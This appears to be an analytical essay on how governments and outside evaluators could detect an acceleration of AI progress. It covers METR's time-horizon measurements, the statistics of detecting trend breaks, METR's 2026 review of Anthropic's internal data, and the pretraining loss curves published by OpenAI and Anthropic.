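Adding harder tasks narrows the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, it ran from 1.8 to 20.4 hours with METR's original tasks and runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours with the larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the new set take people eight hours or longer. But the new tasks also shortened the measured doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, which makes progress look 22% faster although the models were no better. That difference is about the size of the smallest speedup in the table above.

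Choices in the analysis matter more as models become too capable for the tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Such a correction changes the slope of the trend as well as its level.

Errors that affect all models alike distort the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend itself could be wrong.

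Tenfold gains in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons were in the easier range from early 2023 until late 2024, so their real progress in those years was probably slower than the horizons imply. Correcting for this would make the 2024 acceleration look larger.

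Publication adds another delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that new measurements may come some time after a model's release and that METR skips some models. On 6 October 2026, the page's last logged update was five months old, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR released a new set of results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Such tasks fill a gap in the evidence about 2024, but people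 have to grade them, and there is no long record of past scores in which to look for a break in the trend.

### Faster algorithms are harder to detect than faster progress

Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress less than doubles the pace of capability growth, because hardware supplies part of that growth. In the earlier example, effective compute went from growing 12× a year to growing 36× a year. On a logarithmic scale that is only 44% faster, so an ECI trend of 14 points a year would become about 20. With 12 models a year, a monitor would need about 11 months for an 80% chance of detecting this change, compared with 7 months if capability growth doubled.

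Even then, the monitor would have detected only faster progress, which a hardware boom could also produce. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the monitor has to subtract the contribution of compute from each model's score, and any error in the compute estimate adds noise to what remains. In this example, a compute estimate that is within a factor of 3 at 90% confidence adds noise of nearly 4 points, about twice the noise in the ECI score itself. The next table shows how long, with this added noise, the monitor would wait for an 80% chance of detecting that algorithmic progress had doubled in pace.

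| Accuracy of each compute estimate | Added noise, ECI points | Time to 80% odds of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 11 months |
| Within a factor of 3 | 3.8 | 19 months |
| Within a factor of 10 | 7.9 | 29 months |
| Within a factor of 31 | 11.8 | 37 months |

The factors come from Epoch AI's confidence grades, and leading closed models seem to have no public estimates in the best grade. On these assumptions, a doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress would show up in public data only after two or three years, and a smaller speedup would take longer.

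The calculation treats the errors as independent. If outsiders overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the slope would not change and the delay would be shorter. An error that grows over time, such as missing a rising share of post-training compute, is worse than random noise because data on more models does not average it out.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also estimates capability growth more precisely than gains in algorithmic efficiency. Its 95% interval for the yearly rise in frontier ability is 0.45 to 0.67 units, or within about 20% of the midpoint. To estimate efficiency gains, the paper looks for later models that matched an earlier model's ability with less compute. The implied gain ranges from 2× to 400× a year, depending on the level of ability. With that much uncertainty, a monitor would be unlikely to detect a doubling in the rate of efficiency gains.

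### Early warning or fewer false alarms

A government can get an earlier warning by accepting weaker evidence. The table below shows what happens six months after a possible change in the ECI trend, under the same assumptions as before (12 models a year, 2 points of noise and an old trend of 14 points a year).

| Alarm threshold | False alarm if nothing changed | Alarm if progress doubled | Alarm if progress rose 20% |
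|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 16% | 93% | 31% |
| 2 standard errors | 2% | 68% | 7% |
| 3 standard errors | 0.1% | 30% | 0.6% |

The government can catch nearly every doubling if it uses the lowest threshold and accepts a false alarm in one check out of six. Even that threshold misses more than two thirds of 20% rises. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because six months of public scores contain too little information to show a rise that small reliably.

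Tracking more measures makes a monitor more likely to detect a speedup, but also more likely to mistake noise for one. If a monitor checks ten independent measures against the two-standard-error threshold, there is a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. Bringing that chance back to about 2% requires a threshold of 2.8 standard errors for each measure. The higher threshold lengthens the wait for an 80% chance of an alarm on any given measure by about a fifth, from 7 to 8 months for a doubling and from 19 to 23 months for a 20% rise. Repeating the checks every month also raises the risk of a false alarm, but more slowly than adding independent measures does, because consecutive checks share most of their data.

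False alarms are more likely if analysts choose the measure, the start date and the type of curve after seeing the results. With a choice of four measures, eight curves and any start date from 2023 onwards, someone could find an apparent break in most years. To guard against this, Epoch AI chose the six-month prediction error as its main criterion in advance and repeated the analysis with four ways of preparing the data. A government could go further and publish its measures, threshold and schedule before the data are available.

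The right threshold also depends on what the alarm triggers. Asking developers for their training records does little harm if the alarm is false, so one standard error may be enough for that. An order to stop a training run would need much stronger evidence, and those records are more likely to provide it than another six months of benchmark scores.

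## METR's investigation of faster progress inside Anthropic

Outsiders would need two or three years of public data to notice a doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress, mainly because they have to guess how much compute each developer uses. In 2026 METR gained access to Anthropic's records, so it did not have to guess. On 5 November it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and that help from AI systems probably had. These claims need different data, and Anthropic let METR publish much more about the pace of progress than about its causes.

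### Eleven weeks with the company's records

The Associated Press reported that Anthropic invited METR to review its data and interview its staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). During the same weeks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

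Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's own list of what it examined, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

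METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check might have shown whether capabilities research was getting a growing share, which could speed up progress even if total compute stayed the same.

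### A steeper line on the internal index

METR measured the pace of progress with the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how one analyses the scores:

| Analysis of the AECI | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9× (1.5× to 2.8×) |
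| METR, range across other reasonable choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4× |
| Anthropic, in an earlier system card | about 1.7× |

METR's overall judgement of about 2× also draws on evidence that it could not publish. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3× or 3×. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it applies to more open-ended work. Anthropic's benchmarks are becoming too easy for its best models.

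The 1.4× figure deserves more attention than it has received. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The gap could also exist because other developers sped up earlier. Their models would then make the old trend steeper, so Anthropic's recent progress would look less unusual.

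Scores from unreleased models were important because those from released models could be explained more simply by a single jump, after which progress continued at its old rate. The jump would have been Mythos Preview, which scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model, suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusual amount of compute to train it, in which case later models could return to a slower pace.

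A rough calculation shows how later models can distinguish a single jump from a lasting speedup. dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the old trend was about 15 points a year, and the steeper line would be about 14 points above it after a year. Mythos Preview was only about 6 points above the old trend, so after a single jump, later models should have stayed about 6 points above it. Scores with errors of a few points can distinguish 6 from 14, provided the series continues long enough after the jump. The unreleased models extended the series, and Mowshowitz concludes that they rule out a single jump.

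The published scores don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller speedup. When dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the steeper line began ten weeks after the jump. Both versions seemed to fit well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with released ones, and took them to be other versions of the same models. If so, they add less information than two separate models would. The evidence for some increase in slope is good, but an increase of 1.6× fits the published scores about as well as one of 1.9×.

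### Why faster compute growth is not the explanation

dprkay quotes METR as saying it was confident the acceleration was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". A developer's records can support such confidence even though nobody knows exactly how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

Suppose again that compute used to grow 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, so effective compute grew 12×. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 144× in a year, as much as it used to grow in two. If efficiency still grew 3× a year, compute would have to grow 48×, which is 12 times its normal growth. Anyone with the training records would see an increase that large, even if the records were off by a factor of two.

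An outsider could easily miss the difference, because the errors in public compute estimates are large enough to hide it. Access to internal data helped most with this part of the question, because it replaced the largest source of error in outside estimates with a number the company already had.

Hardware still contributed, since training compute kept growing and kept improving the models. METR claims only that this growth didn't speed up. A developer could also get more from the same total compute by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. That counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, but it need not involve any help from AI.

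Hardware can also speed up progress indirectly, because researchers with more chips can run more experiments and may find better methods sooner. The gain then appears as algorithmic efficiency, although chips helped to produce it. Records of training compute alone would not show the chips' contribution, because they leave out the compute used for experiments.

If Mythos Preview's training compute was on trend, it is unclear why the model was so much better than the later Opus 4.7. dprkay suggests that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may have used much less compute than the trend predicts. That would fit METR's statement, but only someone with the compute figures could confirm it.

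### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The percentage refers to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If progress is now 2 times the historical rate, AI would account for 0.8 of the 1.0 increase. Without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before.

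The uncertainty in the speedup makes AI's contribution uncertain too. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it adds about a quarter of the historical pace at a 1.3× speedup and 1.6 times the historical pace at a 3× speedup.

If compute growth did not cause the acceleration, something other than AI still could have. Anthropic may have hired more researchers, run more experiments, moved compute to reinforcement learning, or found an unusually good idea. But a factor can explain the acceleration only if it changed too. If the company was hiring at the same rate as before, hiring helps explain the earlier pace but not the increase. METR had data on staff numbers and AI use, so it could compare when they changed with when progress sped up.

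METR's full argument is not public. Ajeya Cotra reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with the faster progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted version. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also noted that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause.

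Not all the researchers in the published interviews attributed the acceleration mainly to AI. By dprkay's count, one of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment named hiring as the biggest factor, and another named it as one of the two biggest. A researcher identified only as L favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to the pace in October 2026, after a year in which Anthropic's models had become more useful to its researchers.

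Bot Mutiny adds that, according to METR, AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Most of the effect must therefore come from people working faster with AI.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra calculated how much AI would need to help researchers in order to double the pace of progress. Training compute supplies part of that progress and has not sped up, so algorithmic progress has to more than double. If compute and algorithms each used to supply half, algorithmic progress must become 3 times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty in the speedup and in AI's share of it.

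Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, in a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, doubling research output takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that the necessary gain is perhaps 10×, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. By this she means that a researcher would get ten days' work done in one day, which is worth more than having a team of ten.

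Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12× from the company's internal models, close to Cotra's figure. But there is good reason to distrust staff reports. Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey had too few respondents, poorly framed questions and overly coarse answer options, and Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately.

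Staff reports had already met with disbelief in the spring, when Anthropic reported a 4× productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would make the company indifferent between keeping its AI tools and losing them but having every technical employee do four hours' work in one, including in meetings. The essay called a gain of that size very unlikely.

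We can run Cotra's formula in reverse to see what the reports imply. If labour becomes 4 times as productive, algorithmic progress doubles, and if compute supplies half of all progress, overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast. If labour becomes 12 times as productive, overall progress becomes about 2.2 times as fast. The second figure is close to METR's estimate but supports it only weakly, because the result depends on the assumed importance of experiments and the calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

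### A speedup that OpenAI had already been through?

One objection to the AI explanation comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that dates from 2024 but includes a response to METR's assessment. Nostalgebraist argues that the industry-wide speedup of 2024 was really a speedup at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier and so largely determined the industry trend. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year.

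Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, and the change is visible even in the public index. As with OpenAI's earlier speedup, the slope roughly doubled, and progress was approximately linear before and after. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause. Anthropic may have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first, the frontier should be moving at four times its original pace, but each company has sped up only once.

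nostalgebraist proposes a one-time increase in slope, which METR's evidence against a single jump doesn't rule out. The unreleased models show that Anthropic's scores kept rising at the faster rate after Mythos Preview, so a one-time increase in level can't account for them, but a one-time increase in slope would produce the same steeper line. The steeper trend that Epoch AI found for reasoning models suggests that reinforcement learning can have this effect.

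The objection would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4× when other developers are included. By October 2025 OpenAI had been progressing at its faster pace for about a year, so its models would already have raised the baseline.

The two accounts are partly compatible because they concern different periods. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance could be sustaining it now. METR allows for this, since it attributes part of the initial change to non-AI factors. The disagreement is about how the pace would change today if Anthropic's researchers lost their AI tools.

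Internal data could help settle whether the speedup came only from reinforcement learning. If it did, Anthropic's pretraining methods should be improving no faster than before. Efficiency gains in both stages would be harder to explain that way. Records of compute for each stage would also show whether reinforcement learning grew sharply at the time of the speedup. METR had measures of both stages, but the published trend in overall scores cannot separate them. On the public evidence alone, nostalgebraist's reading is about as good as METR's. The reason to prefer METR's is that its staff saw data that bear directly on the question.

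### What the result implies about feedback

If AI did cause most of the speedup, then the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems has already begun. But one year at about twice the old pace isn't enough to tell whether the loop will keep getting faster.

Cotra points out that even sustaining the new pace requires AI's contribution to keep growing. Suppose research effort, counting both people and experiments, used to double every year, and efficiency grew 3× a year as a result. Going three times as fast means fitting three years of growth into one, so efficiency would grow 27× a year and effort would have to grow 8×. Hiring and new chips would still only double effort each year, so AI would have to supply another factor of 4 every year. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would drift back towards its old rate.

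If AI is the cause, its help would therefore have to keep increasing to sustain a steady but faster trend. Cotra thinks better models could provide more than enough help, and her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that each improvement in the models will continue to improve research enough.

If the loop is strengthening, a monitor would expect the slope to get steeper over time. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently. That would fit the pattern, but the scores are too noisy to show it reliably. METR's estimate of 1.9× is higher than the estimate of about 1.7× in an Anthropic system card because METR added more models to largely the same data. The increase reflects a better estimate and doesn't show that the pace rose between the two dates.

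Costs may slow the loop. According to OpenAI data that dprkay cites, the researchers there who used AI the most were using $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, dprkay argues, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

Larger training runs may also have produced some of the measured efficiency gains. Tom Davidson proposes that companies also measure new methods at the previous year's compute budget. This would help separate gains that persist at the old budget, which could continue without more hardware, from those that need a larger budget and so would depend on further growth in compute.

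METR looked for obstacles to further acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent it. He regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. That analysis may be the most important missing part for a government, which would need to respond very differently if a factor of 2 were about to level off than if it were about to become a factor of 4.

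### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment without METR's agreement, but METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", although METR could state its main conclusions freely.

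The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a rival that learned how quickly a certain method was improving, or where Anthropic expected to get stuck, would know where to put its own researchers. Unfortunately, a government would need much of the same information to tell whether a speedup was driven by AI or had another cause.

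A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, this includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also notes that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it some incentive not to criticise them.

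Readers can still test part of the first claim because the AECI scores are on a graph, and dprkay was able to fit different lines to them. But the scores depend on internal benchmarks that nobody outside can inspect. Readers also have to trust METR that training compute didn't grow faster, and they can't check its 80% estimate or its view of the bottlenecks.

Full publication would not resolve all the uncertainty. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full version, which would at least let other experts test METR's interpretation.

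### The factor of two in the August risk report

Before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 public risk report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

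The private version, which METR received, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a statement left out of the public version. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

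The difference matters because Anthropic had made a factor of two part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. According to Cotra's description of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly attributable to AI and not to compute or other inputs. The company stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

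METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that existed on 15 July. It agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

"A factor of 2" can refer to different things, which is part of the trouble. The next table uses METR's central estimates (a doubled pace, with 80% of the increase due to AI) and assumes that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally.

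| Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|
| All capability progress now, compared with before October 2025 | 2.0× |
| All capability progress now, compared with now but without AI help | 1.7× |
| Algorithmic progress now, compared with now but without AI help | 2.1× |

On the same evidence, a company could truthfully report that AI speeds up its overall progress by less than a factor of 2 and its algorithmic research by more than a factor of 2. A threshold needs to specify which speedup it refers to. The baseline also matters. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's old trend was slow because the company had not yet benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning. The fastest rate it could have sustained without AI help would then be higher than METR's baseline, so the company would be further from the threshold.

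### Which internal data did the work

| Question | Most useful internal data | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Did progress speed up? | AECI scores, including those of unreleased models | The fit of the trend, but not the internal benchmarks |
| Did faster growth in training compute cause it? | Training compute over time | Nothing beyond METR's statement |
| Did AI help cause it? | Measures for each training stage, staff numbers, AI use and interviews | A few quotations and rough consistency checks |

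Of these sources, the scores of unreleased models and the compute records did the most to narrow the possibilities. The scores made a single jump at Mythos Preview an unlikely explanation, and the compute records ruled out the main hardware explanation. Any large developer routinely keeps both. An inspector could read them without knowing how the new methods work, so a company could disclose them to a regulator without revealing its most valuable research.

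No comparable record isolates the effect of AI assistance. Anthropic adopted AI tools throughout the company while it was hiring and changing its training methods, and no group worked without the tools as a comparison. If some teams had done similar research with older models for a few months, METR could have compared their results with everyone else's. As it is, even an investigator with full access has to judge what the company would have achieved without AI assistance.

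## The pretraining loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

METR had to work inside Anthropic to see how the company's models improved from one training run to the next. Within a month of METR's assessment, OpenAI and then Anthropic published part of that record, the pretraining loss of their models going back several years. Loss is a cleaner measure than benchmark scores because it depends only on the first stage of training and responds smoothly to compute. However, both companies plotted loss against time, so the curves show how fast pretraining improved but not whether hardware or better methods improved it.

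### What OpenAI released

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained. OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out sample of code from its own codebase.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. He wants developers to compare their models by how well they predict. He knew that competitors would learn from the numbers where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

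*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity. The model reads the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. We take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then average these values over the whole text. If a model gave two correct pieces probabilities of 50% and 25%, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity is their average, 1.04.

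The next table shows the probabilities that correspond to some of the OpenAI values listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The averages are geometric means.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct piece | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
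| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative capabilities, which it expects |

### The bend in February 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham for METR, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's data, which covers 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. Other fits give a speedup of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take OpenAI about five months at the new pace, compared with more than three years at the old one.

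Steady research and investment would have produced the opposite shape. If OpenAI's effective compute had grown by the same factor every year, its loss would have fallen more and more slowly, because the power law that Weng describes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) is straight only on logarithmic axes and flattens on ordinary ones.

The slow period was flatter than 0.022 a year suggests. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than that rate would produce in the whole period up to the bend, and then barely changed for almost three years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss, as do GPT-4.5 and the much later GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, and OpenAI went back to smaller models after it. The line through the earlier models therefore partly reflects choices about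 size, and choosing a different starting model could make the 2026 speedup look larger or smaller.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded on 4 December, when its chief science officer published the company's loss curve next to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

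The heights of the two curves can't be compared, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. The choice of text alone can change the loss threefold. For *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, an AI company that builds coding agents, tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro and measured a loss of 0.202 on private code, 0.404 on research papers and 0.678 on solutions to mathematics problems.

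The shapes of the two curves can be compared, with some care. Techkoll reports that METR updated its post to say that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. This is partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat until 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, so the same pace in 2026 would look like a sharper break at OpenAI.

### From loss to effective compute

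Turning a fall in loss into effective compute takes a scaling law with a floor:

L = E + a · C⁻ᵇ

C is effective compute and E is the irreducible loss, so a developer can reduce only L − E. Cutting L − E by 10% takes 0.9^(−1/b) times as much effective compute, which is 8.2 times as much if the exponent b is 0.05 and 2.9 times as much if b is 0.1.

Outsiders don't know b or E for OpenAI's code test. Pachocki lists the unknown floor as one of the difficulties with using loss. The next table shows how much this matters for the fall from 0.91 to 0.76, which is about a year's progress at the new pace. GPT-5.2 was still at roughly 0.91.

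| Assumed floor E | b = 0.05 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37× | 6× | 3× |
| 0.2 | 115× | 11× | 5× |
| 0.4 | 1,060× | 33× | 10× |

The corners of the table are less likely than the middle, because the two assumptions are linked. Fitting a higher floor to the same data generally gives a larger exponent. The plausible range still covers more than a factor of ten.

Magic's data show that one can't simply look up the exponent. The company trained models with roughly 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Successive tenfold increases in compute cut the loss on private code by 10%, 9% and 4%. Assuming the loss has no floor, the exponent is about 0.04 for the first two steps and 0.02 for the last. The exponent could have fallen because Magic was approaching a floor, or because the largest run was less well tuned.

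By the same calculation, the fall of 0.022 a year before 2026 corresponds to effective compute growing only 1.2× to 2.4× a year, whichever value in the table is used. Yet the industry's physical compute alone grew about 5× a year, according to Epoch AI. For 2026, the middle of the table implies growth close to 12× a year, the product of ordinary growth in compute (4×) and in efficiency (3×). On this reading, the flat stretch of OpenAI's curve is the unusual part, and much of the "acceleration" is a return to normal growth.

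### Dividing out the hardware

Suppose the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 was worth 33 times more effective compute. The loss curve would be the same whether OpenAI used 20 times as much physical compute for the newer model and made its methods 1.7 times as efficient, or used 3 times as much physical compute and made its methods 11 times as efficient.

Raschka would have liked to see the same chart with training FLOP along the bottom. Magic published one like that for its own models, and it shows what becomes possible. Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on private code with 48 times less compute, a figure anyone can read off the chart. The comparison also exposes a weakness that a single test would hide:

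| Open model | Private code | Research papers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48× | 45× | 127× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47× | 35× | 15× |

Each number is how many times less compute Magic says it needs to match the model. The two open models look equally inefficient on code, but one looks eight times less efficient than the other on mathematics. The most likely reason is that their developers trained them on different amounts of mathematical text. OpenAI's curve uses only code, so any efficiency estimate from it would apply only to code.

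OpenAI could show how much more efficient its pretraining became by releasing the training compute of four models, which is much less than a full chart. Two models with the same loss on the same test have the same effective compute, so the ratio of their physical compute is the gain in efficiency, whatever the exponent or the floor. OpenAI's data already contain two such pairs, GPT-4 with GPT-5.2, which covers almost three years of progress, and GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5, which covers more than a year. Outside estimates of training compute are too rough for this, since even the best-graded ones leave the ratio uncertain by a factor of almost 5.

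Outsiders have rough evidence about both Anthropic's training compute and its pretraining loss. METR concluded from internal data that the company's training compute had not grown faster than before. If the loss still fell faster in 2026, Anthropic's pretraining methods were probably improving faster too. That would count against nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's recent speedup was only the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning. The evidence is thin because the change in Anthropic's loss curve is indistinct, and the company could have moved compute from reinforcement learning to pretraining while the total stayed on trend.

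### Why did OpenAI's loss start to fall?

**Larger runs.** OpenAI may have started training bigger models again. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its supply of chips kept growing during that time, so once it fixed the problem, it could use several years' worth of new hardware within a few months. According to gw, five or six months separate the first of the new models, code-named Spud, from the base model behind GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI could have fit in a few overlapping runs of increasing size.

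**Stored-up human research.** OpenAI's researchers presumably kept finding better methods during the flat years but had no large run to use them in. gw cites the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, at the bend in METR's fit. gw regards the stored-up research, together with the larger runs, as the default explanation that any alternative must improve on, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

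**AI-assisted research.** OpenAI's models may have helped its researchers find better pretraining methods. This is a weak explanation for the bend itself, because most of the research behind a model from March 2026 must have been done earlier, when AI tools were less capable. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which implies that it had not yet happened when he wrote. AI assistance more plausibly explains the latest part of the curve, between Spud and GPT-6.2.

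Log-perplexity is an average per token (a small piece of text), and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and an equally good model's log-perplexity rises from 0.91 to 0.96. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. An uncorrected change would hide some progress in 2024, making the flat stretch look too flat, but it wouldn't explain a steep fall two years later.

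The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a different fault, which is that a test made of code may overstate how much models have improved in general, because developers have put more emphasis on code in recent years. Patel and Han avoided loss for a related reason, since a fixed test favours whichever training text resembles it. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some reassurance. It measured open-weight models' loss on code, on web text and on a miscellaneous mix, and found that the three correlated strongly. However, OpenAI's training may lean towards code more than the training of those models does.

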